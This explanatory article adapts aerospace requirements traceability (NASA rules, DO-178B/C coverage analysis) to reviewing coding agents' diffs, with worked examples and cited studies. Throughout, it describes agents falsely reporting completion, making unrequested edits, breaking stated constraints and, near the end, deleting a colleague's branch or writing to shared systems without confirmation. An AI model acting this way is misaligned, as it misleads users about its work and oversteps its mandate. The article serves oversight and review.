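# Bidirectional requirements traceability for checking the work of AI coding agents

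## What is bidirectional traceability, and what can it show about an agent's work?

Bidirectional traceability is a method of checking engineering work against its requirements. An engineer records which part of the work serves which requirement, then reads that record in both directions, from each requirement to the work that implements it and from each piece of work back to a requirement that justifies it. Aerospace projects have long kept such records. The same method applies to the work of AI coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that edit files and run commands in a software project for a user.

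Suppose an online shop exports its orders as JSON, XML and CSV files. A developer asks an agent to put the dates in the JSON and XML exports into the international standard format and to leave the CSV export alone. The agent rewrites the date code for JSON, imports the date library that the new code needs and writes a test. It doesn't change the XML export. It also adds a cache to the function that looks up customers, which the developer didn't ask for. It runs the project's tests, all of them pass, and it reports that the task is complete. The tests pass because none of them covers dates in the XML file, and because the cache doesn't break anything they do cover.

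The shop is invented, but both of the agent's faults are common. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, lists among its failure types partial fixes, such as updating JSON but not XML, and patches that include unrelated edits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% said they often saw an agent claim completion while parts were missing or broken, and 51% said they step in because an agent has changed more than they requested. The respondents were volunteers reporting their impressions, so these percentages don't measure how often agents make these mistakes.

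Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search the logs of 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back against the agent. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 38% involved the agent violating something the developer had explicitly specified, 23% involved a false report on the state of the work, and 10% involved action beyond the request (an episode can have more than one label). The 10% figure probably understates unrequested work, because an episode counted only if the developer complained. The second check discarded roughly 2,060 candidate records in which the model had faulted the agent for an unrequested action but the developer showed no dissatisfaction. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes that kept the label for going beyond the request. Some of the actions in the discarded records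 were no doubt welcome, but a developer who doesn't notice an unrequested addition, such as a cache, can't object to it.

A requirement is one condition that the finished work must meet, stated so that a reader can check it on its own. The shop task has three: JSON dates, XML dates and an unchanged CSV export. The CSV requirement is a constraint, a requirement to leave something as it is, so an agent meets it by making no change. A specification is the document that sets out the requirements, and for an agent it may be just the user's prompt. An issue is an entry in a project's tracker that reports a bug or requests a feature, and it can serve as an agent's task. A diff lists the lines that a piece of work adds to the code and removes from it. A hunk is a block of adjacent changed lines within a diff, and it is usually the unit that a reviewer traces. A commit is a set of changes saved to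 the project's history with a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main code, which the project's maintainers can review first.

### From what the user wanted to what the agent built

*An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the standard definition of requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to deployment, use and later revision. The paper divides that life at the point when someone writes the requirement into the specification. Pre-requirements-specification (pre-RS) traceability covers everything before that point, such as who wanted the requirement and why. Post-RS traceability covers what became of the requirement afterwards in the design, code and tests.

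Their studies involved more than 100 practitioners, and they attributed most of the problems blamed on poor traceability to the pre-RS side. In *Requirements Tracing*, Jarke (1998) still judged the post-RS side much better understood and observed that the official standards for systems engineering concentrated on it. The 1994 finding concerns human teams of that period, so it applies to agents only by analogy. If the analogy holds, it limits what tracing an agent's diff can show, because a reviewer can compare the diff only with what somebody wrote down.

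*Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) makes much the same point about agents. It defines intent as what a team agrees it wants from a change, stated intent as the written form, and the intent gap as whatever the team wanted but did not write down. When people built the software, someone usually closed the gap as they worked, but an agent has only the material it is given and what it learned in training.

There is some evidence, from a small sample, that agents poorly handle differences between what a user asks for and what the task needs. For *BASIS* (2026), annotators read logged sessions and compared the two. They differed in 47 sessions, and following the instruction literally would have failed in all of them. Agents followed it literally in 22. In 16 they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken understanding of the problem. They recognized the difference and acted to address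 it in only 9.

A trace would not help here, as an episode from Tang and colleagues shows. A developer working on a page of trending memes asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scrolling, and the developer's next message asked how to get to the next page. A reviewer could easily link the scrolling code to the request for pagination and would find nothing missing or extra, yet the developer apparently wanted page controls. The problem arose when the developer put the wish into words, a step the diff does not record. Tang and colleagues found that the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt in 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent.

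Some requirements are never written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a business rule that only a subject-matter expert knows. It proposes recording the rejected patch and the reason for rejecting it. This puts the rule in writing, so reviewers can check later changes against it.

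Written requirements can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, includes a system in which a coordinating agent hands coding work to a sub-agent in a free-text message. In one build, a tool for reviewing contracts, the message left out the name of the field that held the uploaded file. The sub-agent's code looked for the file under three other names, and the finished tool never read the contract. The sub-agent may still have done everything it was asked to do in the message. A trace therefore has to start from the user's own words, or the earliest surviving text, rather than from an agent's restatement of them.

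### The forward trace and the backward trace

Forward tracing means looking for the changes that implement each requirement, and backward tracing means looking for the requirement that justifies each change. Both produce trace links, which are recorded claims that a given change serves a given requirement.

The older literature uses these terms a little differently. Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability* defines backward traceability as tracing a requirement to its source, such as a person, an institution or a law, but adds that in practice people also trace a component back to its requirement. Jarke avoids the confusion by separating links on the stakeholders' side of a requirement from links on the system's side. Only the system's side matters for reading a diff. On that side, links forward from requirements show which component is responsible for each requirement, and links backward to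 requirements help verify compliance and catch gold-plating, which is design that no requirement calls for.

In the shop task, the forward trace shows new code for the JSON dates but none for the XML dates. This is underreach, meaning the agent has left part of the requested work undone. The CSV constraint, by contrast, is met if the diff contains no change to that export.

The backward trace goes through the same diff hunk by hunk. The new date code and its test both link to the JSON requirement. The developer did not mention the import line, but the date code will not run without it, so it counts as a supporting change, which is a change that nobody explicitly requested but that a requested change needs. No requirement mentions the cache and no requested change depends on it, so it is an orphan change, the usual sign of overreach, or work outside the request.

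An orphan change can be legitimate. In *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, Westfall (2006) gives two explanations for work that traces to no requirement. Either the project needs the work and the requirement is missing, or someone has gold-plated the product by adding something it doesn't need. For example, customer lookups may have been so slow that large exports failed, and the developer would have asked for a cache had they known. A trace can't show which explanation is right, but it narrows the question to a few lines of code.

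The backward trace works best when the user didn't ask for a change. In another episode from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and forced the whole document into a 4:3 format. The developer then said that the entire presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The format change is an orphan because the developer had asked only for an explanation. A reviewer could have flagged it without knowing which format the developer preferred.

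People usually keep trace links in a traceability matrix, a table with requirements as rows, changes as columns and a mark for each link. An empty row is a requirement that no change serves, which is a problem unless the requirement is a constraint or the old code already met it. An empty column is an orphan change. According to NASA's software handbook, two-way tracing is valuable because it exposes these same problems, missing functionality and extra functionality. Coding agents seldom supply the table. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) points out that AI-generated code typically lacks explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. Someone therefore has to make those links.

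A trace of the diff also covers only what ends up in the diff. Many of the violations Tang and colleagues counted concern how the agent behaved, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, or marking a task as done without approval. Wu and colleagues note that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any sign in the code. Catching such behavior requires a log of the agent's actions, and only 20% of their respondents said they log or audit them.

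### Why a linked requirement may still be unmet

Now suppose the agent had edited the XML export but swapped the month and the day. The change concerns the XML requirement, so the link is sound and the row is no longer empty, but the dates are still wrong. A trace link shows that a change is relevant to a requirement. To judge whether the change is correct, someone has to read the code or run it.

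Pinheiro makes this distinction for tests. The links show which tests a team has assigned to a requirement, but someone has to read the tests to find out which ones actually check it, unless the rules for making a link already guarantee that linked tests do.

Holbrook, Hayes and Dekhtyar, in *Toward Automating Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, treat the judgment as a separate step after tracing, with a finished traceability matrix as its input. Their software splits each requirement, and each design passage linked to it, into short phrases. It then proposes which design phrases address which requirement phrases, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the matches. In one of their sample requirements, a component that counts repeated errors must replace an error's code when its count passes 250 in a reporting period. The replacement is a sequence that includes the original code and the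 count. A design passage about counting errors would clearly link to this requirement but could still omit the threshold, the replacement or the contents of the sequence, and only a phrase-by-phrase reading would show the omission. Even if the design covers every phrase of the requirement, the code may not fully implement that design, because the matching compares only the two texts.

Agents sometimes fail to meet a requirement they have understood. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines specification satisficing as when an agent considers a choice that would meet a requirement but commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In the paper's example, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The agent preferred to keep an existing error, though the task didn't state that preference,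 and its version failed 2 of the 69 tests. A forward trace would most likely still have found code for that requirement in the right place.

Tests caught the fault in that case, and running tests is the obvious way to check that a linked requirement is satisfied. But tests only check the code they run. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares two fixes to a module that still used names from Python 2, an old version of the language. The human developer defined the names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both fixes passed the tests for that task and the next one. In a later task that built on the agent's fix, 8 of 10 tests failed because the names were undefined in code the agent hadn't changed.

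Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Serve*, measured how wider tests changed the pass rate of agents' patches to software that runs language models for users. Nineteen of the tasks had end-to-end tests, which start the real server and send it requests. The pass rate was 69.4% without those tests and 45.9% with them, so about a third of the patches that passed the other tests did not work in the complete system.

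Human reviewers are stricter still. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR had four open-source maintainers review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches and would have refused to merge about half of those that had passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers also apply standards that the issues don't state, so a rejected patch may still have met every stated requirement.

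## How do spacecraft and aircraft projects use traces to find missing and extra functions?

Engineers on aerospace projects link each requirement to the design, code and tests for it. They also use the tests to look for code with no corresponding requirement.

### NASA's required links and its rule for orphans

Under *SWE-052*, NASA's rule on bidirectional traceability, a software project's manager is responsible for recording links between certain pairs of artifacts and keeping them up to date. The required pairs depend on the class of the software. NASA (2022) puts software for crewed spacecraft in class A, software for uncrewed spacecraft and large aircraft in class B, and mission support software in class C. Class D covers basic science and engineering research, and class F covers business and general office computing. The rule lists no links for class E, which covers design concepts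 and early research.

| Required link | Classes A, B and C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements and software requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software requirements and system hazards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software requirements and design components | Yes | No | No |
| Design components and code | Yes | No | No |
| Software requirements and verifications, such as tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
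| Software requirements and non-conformances (recorded defects) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only class A to C projects need links that reach the code, and those links pass through the design. To find out why a function exists, an engineer traces it back to a design component and then to a requirement. A class D or class F project can comply without linking any code, so the rule would not force its engineers to notice an extra function.

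In NASA's guidance, design components and requirements can be orphans too. *SWE-064*, an older rule that NASA later merged into SWE-052, explicitly applied the idea to source code. The project team and assurance staff, who check the project's work, decide together whether the product needs each orphan. If it does, the team adds the missing design element and requirement. The guidance implies, but doesn't state, that the team removes orphans the product doesn't need.

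Some orphans are justified. When designers split a system into software components, the components need rules for exchanging data, and the system requirements may not include those rules. NASA allows the project to trace these rules to the design decision that made them necessary, or to a general requirement such as "system implementation". The import line in the shop task is justified in the same way.

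Other orphans come from faulty records. In one case NASA describes, independent reviewers received only the changes to a set of requirements. They spent time analyzing deleted requirements and found lower-level requirements whose parents had disappeared. NASA's remedy was to give reviewers a complete copy every month. The forward trace can also mislead, because a requirement may have no code only because the developers haven't started on it yet. NASA therefore advises projects to show reviewers the status of each requirement.

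### Why an untraceable requirement needs a safety assessment

For aircraft, the main guidance is DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, which regulators and manufacturers wrote together. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes DO-178B as the primary means of getting approval for airborne software from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Developers have to meet a list of objectives, which is longer for software whose failure could do more harm. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

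These projects aim for software that does everything its requirements specify and nothing else. An extra function is a hazard because nobody has analyzed how it could fail and a crew might first discover it during an emergency.

Extra functions can enter before anyone writes code. George Romanski, the head of the verification company Verocel, explained high-level and low-level software requirements in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). High-level requirements describe how the software behaves at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code from them directly. An engineer adding that detail may also add behavior that the high-level requirements don't call for.

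If an engineer can't trace a low-level requirement to a parent, it may have introduced a function that the safety analysis never considered, so it must have its own safety assessment. For example, suppose a high-level requirement calls for a warning when fuel falls below a set quantity. A low-level requirement that sets how often the software reads the fuel sensor only adds detail, so the existing safety analysis still covers it. But a low-level requirement that silences other alarms while the warning is showing adds behavior that the high-level requirement doesn't call for.

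DO-178B and DO-178C call an addition of this kind a derived requirement. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that DO-178C defines the term by the requirement's content, where DO-178B relied mainly on the absence of a link. Under DO-178C, a requirement that has a parent is still derived if it specifies behavior beyond what the parent specifies. The alarm-silencing rule could therefore trace to the fuel warning and still need an assessment, which a reviewer who checked only for a link would miss. The developer must also give a reason for each derived requirement.

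Verocel deals with this by recording an explanation wherever a link isn't obvious. Romanski told Electronic Design that auditors kept asking his staff how high-level and low-level requirements were related, since one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. The company now gives each link and explanation its own identifier, version and review status, so a link can fail review just as a requirement can.

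### Structural coverage analysis, step by step

Links between requirements don't show whether the code contains anything extra, so DO-178B adds structural coverage analysis, which finds code that the tests never run.

The engineers first write tests from the requirements alone, covering both normal and abnormal inputs, and then confirm that every requirement has tests. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, this check applies to high-level requirements at levels A to D and to low-level requirements at levels A to C. The tests find missing functions because a test for unimplemented behavior will fail. They don't guarantee that there are no extra functions, because nobody writes a requirements-based test for a function that no requirement mentions.

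Next, the engineers run the tests while a tool records which parts of the code execute, and they list the parts that don't. Levels A to C require statement coverage, which means every statement runs at least once. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

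The stricter measures can expose smaller pieces of unrequested code. Suppose the requirements let an aircraft raise its spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing, only when the wheels are carrying its weight, but the code raises them if the wheels are carrying weight or a maintenance switch is on. One test has weight on the wheels and another has none, and the switch is off in both. The two tests run every statement and produce both outcomes, so they satisfy statement and decision coverage. MC/DC also requires a test in which changing only the switch changes the outcome. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirements-based test does this, and the condition shows up as a coverage gap.

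Testing every combination of conditions would expose the switch too, but the number of tests quickly becomes impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an expression with 36 inputs. At 100 tests a second, testing all 2^36 combinations would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC can generally be achieved with as few as 37 tests. NASA requires full MC/DC for every safety-critical component, and projects that fall short need an approved waiver.

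The last step is to find the cause of each gap. NASA's *SWE-189* gives four possibilities:

- The test is missing. A requirement covers the code, but nobody wrote a test for it, so the team writes one.
- The requirement is missing. The code does something essential that nobody wrote down, so the team adds the requirement and tests the code against it.
- The code is dead or extraneous. It traces to no requirement and the software doesn't need it.
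- The code is deactivated. The developers meant it to run only in certain configurations, and the one under test is not among them.

Romanski adds some technical causes, such as instructions the compiler inserted and checks that guard against conditions a test may be unable to create.

The aviation guidance doesn't allow testers to close a gap by reading the unexecuted code and writing a test that runs it. Any additional test has to come from a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a tester who works from the code tends to take whatever it does as the expected result, and can't discover a requirement that the code leaves out. Writing tests from the code would also spoil the analysis of an agent's work. If the agent in the shop task had written a test for its cache, the cache would no longer appear among the unexecuted code, though the developer still hadn't asked for it.

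### Dead code and deactivated code

Dead code is present because of an error, while deactivated code is included deliberately. For example, a routine that mechanics use on the ground may remain in the aircraft's software during flight without running. Pothon notes that under DO-178C deactivated code traces to requirements and that the developer must design a mechanism to keep it from running by accident.

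NASA describes deactivated code slightly differently, as code that traces to no requirement for the current system. The two descriptions are consistent if the code traces to a requirement for another configuration of the same software. A reviewer who has the requirements for only one configuration could mistake deactivated code for dead code and recommend deleting something another customer needs.

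DO-178C also introduced the wider term extraneous code. According to Pothon, dead code now means only executable code that can't run, while extraneous code includes any code left in by error, whether or not it can run. The developer should remove extraneous code, but code that never reaches the executable program may stay in the source files if the developer has procedures to keep it out of later releases too.

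NASA is more flexible. It advises removing dead code if possible, and its *9.06 Dead Code Exclusion* has engineers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of leaving unused code in place. Removing code can itself introduce faults, which may be a reason to leave harmless code alone late in a project.

### Extra code that runs during a test

Structural coverage analysis is a largely automated backward trace. A tool lists the suspect code, and people only have to explain it. But the tool records which code runs during tests, so it can miss code that runs even though no requirement calls for it.

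The cache in the shop task shows how this happens. A test that exports one order looks up one customer, which runs the lines that store the customer's record. It doesn't run the branch that returns a stored record, so that branch goes on the list. If the test exports two orders from the same customer, the branch runs too. The test then covers the whole cache, so the analysis lists none of it.

The aviation guidance's definition of coverage is meant to prevent this. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an official clarification of DO-178B under which code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behavior with the requirement it traces to. The cache would fail that condition because it traces to no requirement. But a coverage tool can't make the comparison, so a person still has to find the cache by reading the code and looking for its requirement.

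Verocel reduces the problem by measuring a function's coverage with only the tests that trace to that function's requirements, and by discarding the coverage data for code in other files. Romanski criticized companies that start measuring as soon as the system switches on. In their sales pitches, these companies say that startup may cover half the code, but at that point no test has checked what that code does. In the shop example, Verocel's method would ignore the date tests when measuring the customer lookup. The lookup's own tests could still run the cache, so the method makes accidental coverage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

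Romanski says good code should be sufficient, necessary and correct. Code is sufficient if it implements all the intended behavior, which a forward trace checks. It is correct if it produces the expected results when tested. The backward trace concerns necessity. To check this, he looks for code that the requirements-based tests don't execute and treats it as a sign of incomplete requirements or extra behavior. But running code in a test doesn't show that it is necessary, because the product might work just as well without it. Deleting code and rerunning the tests would be a more direct check.

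### What an ordinary agent task lacks

These methods depend on preparation that users of coding agents have seldom done. NASA tells projects to number every requirement, create the traceability matrix at the start, put one person in charge of it and review it at each major milestone. A user's prompt seldom has numbered requirements, so someone must divide it into separate requirements before tracing can begin.

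In avionics, every requirement has tests, so code that the tests never run is suspicious. In an ordinary project, the tests may just be incomplete. Most of the existing code probably has no recorded requirement either, so a backward trace of the whole program would produce a very long list of orphans. Tracing only the agent's diff avoids this.

Aerospace projects also separate the people who write code from those who check it. For the most critical software, DO-178B requires someone other than the developer to do many of the checks. NASA recommends that an independent person design and perform the MC/DC tests of safety-critical code, so that a developer's misreading of a requirement isn't repeated in the test. In the shop task, the agent wrote the code, wrote the new test and said the work was complete. If it had misunderstood the date format, its test would probably have contained the same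 mistake.

The time available for review also differs. Independent reviewers on one project that NASA describes waited about six months for even limited access to the documents and code they needed. An agent can finish a task in minutes, and its user may want to merge the result the same day.

For small projects with little money for tracing, NASA suggests using a spreadsheet and allows teams to trace low-priority requirements lightly or not at all, unless the customer or a regulation requires a full trace. This saves work in forward tracing, but it makes extra functions harder to find in backward tracing, because code that serves an untraced requirement has no link and so looks the same as code that nobody asked for.

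## How is one agent task traced in both directions?

Here is another invented task, small enough to trace completely. A developer maintains a command-line tool whose export command saves records to a CSV file. The developer asks a coding agent to add a `--json` option that saves them as JSON instead, leave the default CSV output unchanged, list the new option in the help text, and return a non-zero exit code if the command can't write the file. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means success, so a script that runs the export every night relies on this code to detect a failure.

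The agent delivers eight hunks with 100 changed lines and reports that the work is complete.

| Hunk | What it does | Changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Reads the `--json` option from the command line | 4 |
| H2 | Adds a function that writes records as JSON | 30 |
| H3 | Imports the JSON library | 1 |
| H4 | Adds a test of the JSON export | 20 |
| H5 | Adds the option to the help text | 2 |
| H6 | Renames a helper function in the CSV code | 6 |
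| H7 | Changes the date format in the CSV output | 1 |
| H8 | Adds a retry loop to an unrelated function that uploads files | 36 |

To trace this work, a reviewer splits the request into requirements and the diff into hunks, links the requirements to the hunks, checks whether the code satisfies each requirement, and then resolves the gaps.

### Splitting the request and the diff

The request contains four requirements. R1 is the JSON option, R2 is the constraint that the CSV output stay unchanged, R3 is the help text, and R4 is the exit code.

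How finely the reviewer splits the request affects what the trace can reveal. If R1 read "add JSON export with proper error handling", it would link to the new JSON code and look complete, and the missing exit code would have no row of its own. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions, requires each rule to be narrow enough for a judge to mark it pass, fail or not applicable from the evidence of the run. The combined R1 is too broad by this standard because the agent added the export but not the exit code.

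*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) sets similar conditions for checklists that a language model uses to grade patches. The items must not overlap, and together they must cover the required behavior. They should also describe what a change achieves rather than one way of coding it. "Adds a function called write_json" would be a poor requirement because an agent could meet R1 by extending an existing function.

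Some requirements come from the project rather than the prompt. A project may keep an instruction file for agents, and *ContextCov* (2026) describes a way to turn the rules in such files into automatic checks. Its example is the file for Visual Studio Code, which covers the build process, coding style and the boundaries between parts of the program. A reviewer should collect these rules and note their sources before linking anything. If the export tool's instruction file required an entry in the list of changes for every new option, that rule would justify the entry, and a diff without it would have a gap.

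Unwritten conventions are harder to handle because the reviewer has no text to link to. The safest course is to leave the change as an orphan and ask the maintainers about it. If they confirm the convention, they can add it to the file.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, give a rule that a program can apply to divide a diff into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file. Blocks separated by at most one unchanged line count as a single unit, and so does an entire new or deleted file. The researchers then sort the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.

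This rule gives consistent results but doesn't account for purpose. If the agent had also needed to update calls to the renamed helper in five other files, H6 would have become at least six units, even though the renaming was a single decision. The rule can also merge changes that serve different purposes. If H6 and H7 were on neighboring lines, they would form one seven-line hunk, and a reviewer who took the whole hunk for a renaming would miss the new date format. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed blocks can cause errors in their own method.

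The reviewer can instead trace a mixed hunk line by line, but some lines may still be hard to classify. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), four people labeled each line of commits that often combined a bug fix with other work. About 11% of the lines were hard to label, and the participants disagreed about them. If a line serves two requirements, the reviewer can record both links.

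### Filling in the matrix

The reviewer can now fill in the traceability matrix.

| Requirement | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | H6 | H7 | H8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: add `--json` | implements | implements | supports | tests | | | | |
| R2: keep CSV output | | | | | | | breaks | |
| R3: update help text | | | | | implements | | | |
| R4: return exit code | | | | | | | | |

The forward trace, read across the rows, shows changes for R1 and R3 but none for R4. The backward trace, read down the columns, shows a justification for each hunk from H1 to H5 but none for H6, H7 or H8, so those three are orphan changes.

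H7 shows why the cells should contain words instead of ticks. H7 clearly concerns R2, so a reviewer might tick that cell, and H7 would then appear justified by the requirement it breaks. Marking H7 as a conflict keeps it on the list of orphans and shows that the agent has violated a constraint.

H6 also touches the CSV code, but R2 only rules out changes to the output, and renaming a function doesn't change the output. If the developer had told the agent not to touch the CSV code, H6 would also break the constraint. The reviewer therefore has to record constraints in the developer's wording.

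Among the orphans, H8 accounts for 36 of the 100 changed lines and H7 for one, so scores computed from this matrix depend on whether one counts hunks or lines. Neither count reflects that H7 does something the developer specifically ruled out.

### Supporting changes and unrequested tests

H3 is an import, like the one that counted as a supporting change in the shop task. A reviewer has to allow changes like this without accepting everything the agent found convenient. Anthropic's guide to prompting its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, suggests limiting an agent to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", but developers could easily disagree about what is clearly necessary.

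Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, use a stricter test. They emptied functions in real projects, had agents write them again and asked a language model to compare the results with the original human code. One of the model's ten labels, "extra edits", was for agents that restored the functions acceptably but also changed other functions or files in ways that were not mechanically required. Three kinds of change count as mechanically required:

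- imports that the requested function uses
- helper functions that it calls
- type definitions that it refers to

The label also excluded any extra edit that had an equivalent in the human version.

A reviewer of an ordinary task has no list of requested functions and usually no human-written version to compare against, so the reviewer first picks out the hunks that implement a requirement directly, here H1, H2 and H5. H3 is a supporting change because it imports the library that H2 uses. H8 is not a supporting change, because none of H1, H2 and H5 depends on the upload function. An import that only the retry loop used would also be an orphan, because a supporting change has to lead back to a requirement.

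H6 would be harder to judge if the new JSON function called the renamed helper. That would justify having the helper, but the helper would work just as well under its old name, so the renaming would still be an orphan.

Patel and colleagues' test covers code that the requested function depends on, but not code that depends on the requested function. If H2 had added a required parameter to a shared function, every existing call would have needed an update. A reviewer could reasonably treat those updates as supporting changes, because the program would fail without them.

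Assigning labels like these still takes some judgment. Patel and colleagues checked 50 of the model's labels by hand and changed 9, although the sample covered all ten kinds of label, not just extra edits.

H4 isn't mechanically required, since the JSON function runs without its test. But many projects wouldn't accept the function without a test. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide to preparing code for review, says that any change that adds or alters logic should include tests of the new behavior.

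Agents often add tests without being specifically asked, but the rate varies by setting. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of successful patches for SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found test changes in only 49.6% of 4,387 pull requests in which agents had modified the code under test.

Researchers have used different methods to avoid penalizing agents for this extra work. Goel and colleagues report test edits separately from code and note that reviewers may welcome many of them. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation when it checks whether an agent left the code unchanged.

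Leaving tests out of a trace would be risky because an edited test can hide a fault. Suppose the agent had changed an existing CSV test to expect the new date format. All the tests would pass even though H7 had broken R2. It is better to link each test to the behavior it checks. H4 then belongs to R1, while a test of the retry loop and the altered CSV test would both be orphans.

### Checking each requirement

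The reviewer next checks every row, including those that already have links. They check R1 by exporting some records with `--json` and loading the file into another program, and R3 by reading the help text.

To check R4, the reviewer tries to export to a folder the tool has no permission to write to. If the command prints a warning and returns zero, the old code didn't meet R4 and the agent has not implemented it.

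*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that automates a similar check. It extracts numbered requirements from the task, makes up a concrete scenario for each and has a language model reason through what the patched code would do in it. In one case, the patch met only six of eight requirements and left one file unchanged. DeskCheck reported both failures, and the agent went back to finish the work. DeskCheck doesn't run the code, so its verdicts depend on the model reasoning correctly.

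R2 needs a different kind of check because it requires the CSV output to stay the same. The reviewer runs the old and new versions of the tool on the same records without the `--json` option and compares the two CSV files. The dates differ, which exposes H7. Comparing the files is more reliable than searching the diff for edits to the CSV code, since an edit to a function that both formats share could also change the CSV output. The comparison covers only the records the reviewer chose, so those records should include dates, empty fields and anything else the tool formats specially.

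Agents sometimes break things that used to work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents received new requirements in stages, and the researchers kept checking the requirements that had already passed. Of these, 11.4% failed a later check.

### Resolving the gaps

R4 is the easiest gap to resolve. The agent should implement the exit code, unless the developer decides it is no longer needed.

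Orphaned changes, which trace to no requirement, need more thought. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) argues that a patch that differs in size from the reference solution needs an explanation before anyone treats the difference as a fault. For example, extra files may be needed to connect the new code to the rest of the project. If the reviewer finds such a reason, they should record it as a link. Otherwise, the developer can add a requirement for the change or have the agent remove it.

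H7 should be removed because it contradicts the request. The decision would be harder if the project's instruction file required the new date format, because the developer would then have to choose between two conflicting written requirements.

H6 could reasonably stay. Google recommends putting refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does, in a separate change. It makes an exception for small cleanups, such as correcting a local variable's name, and leaves developers and reviewers to judge where the boundary lies. H6 renames a function rather than a local variable, but it is only six lines long. If the developer accepts it, the reviewer should record it as an approved orphan rather than add a link to R1, which would make it look as though the agent had kept to the request.

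H8 belongs in a separate change with its own tests. Its retry loop may upload the same file twice if the first attempt succeeds but the server's reply gets lost. Someone reviewing a JSON export would have little reason to look for that.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a case in which a failed patch contained unrequested edits. The task was to add an argument to the code that writes one type of table in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. When other agents reviewed and criticized the work as it went along, the patch grew to 32 lines and failed the hidden tests that the smaller patch had passed. The larger patch removed an existing variable and added a method for reading tables, neither of which the task required. The extra method came from a reviewing agent, which had asked what would happen if a user called it separately.

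Once the agent has dealt with the gaps, the reviewer should trace the whole diff again, because the corrections may have introduced new problems. One round of feedback may not be enough. In the benchmark with evolving requirements, when agents failed a check and received corrective feedback, only 15.4% of stages became fully correct within the two revisions allowed.

### Actions that the diff leaves out

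Suppose the agent also deleted a colleague's branch, a separate line of work in the shared repository, because its name clashed with the one the agent wanted. It then commented on the issue tracker that the JSON option was ready. Neither action appears in the diff. Anthropic includes both among the actions that an agent should confirm with the user first, along with dropping database tables, overwriting shared history and sending messages.

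Both would show up in the agent's trajectory, the full log of its run. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The tool calls show what the agent did, and the messages show what it assumed and what it claimed to have done.

A long, raw log is hard to use. When Luo and colleagues gave reviewing agents the full log as well as the diff, the agents' share of expected review comments rose only from 23.0% to 25.9% on average. It reached 30.4% with an organized map of the log, linked to the evidence. These agents were looking for faults in the code, so the result only indirectly supports organizing a log to find unrequested actions.

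Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, have a language model turn the log into an inventory of actions and assumptions. Each entry gets one of six labels:

- **Requested core:** the work the user asked for.
- **Necessary collateral:** anything else that this work requires.
- **Scope expansion:** work that goes beyond the request.
- **Destructive shortcut:** deleting or disabling something to get the task finished.
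- **Unauthorized write:** writing to a system without permission, especially one that looks live or shared.
- **Silent assumption:** settling an ambiguity without telling the user.

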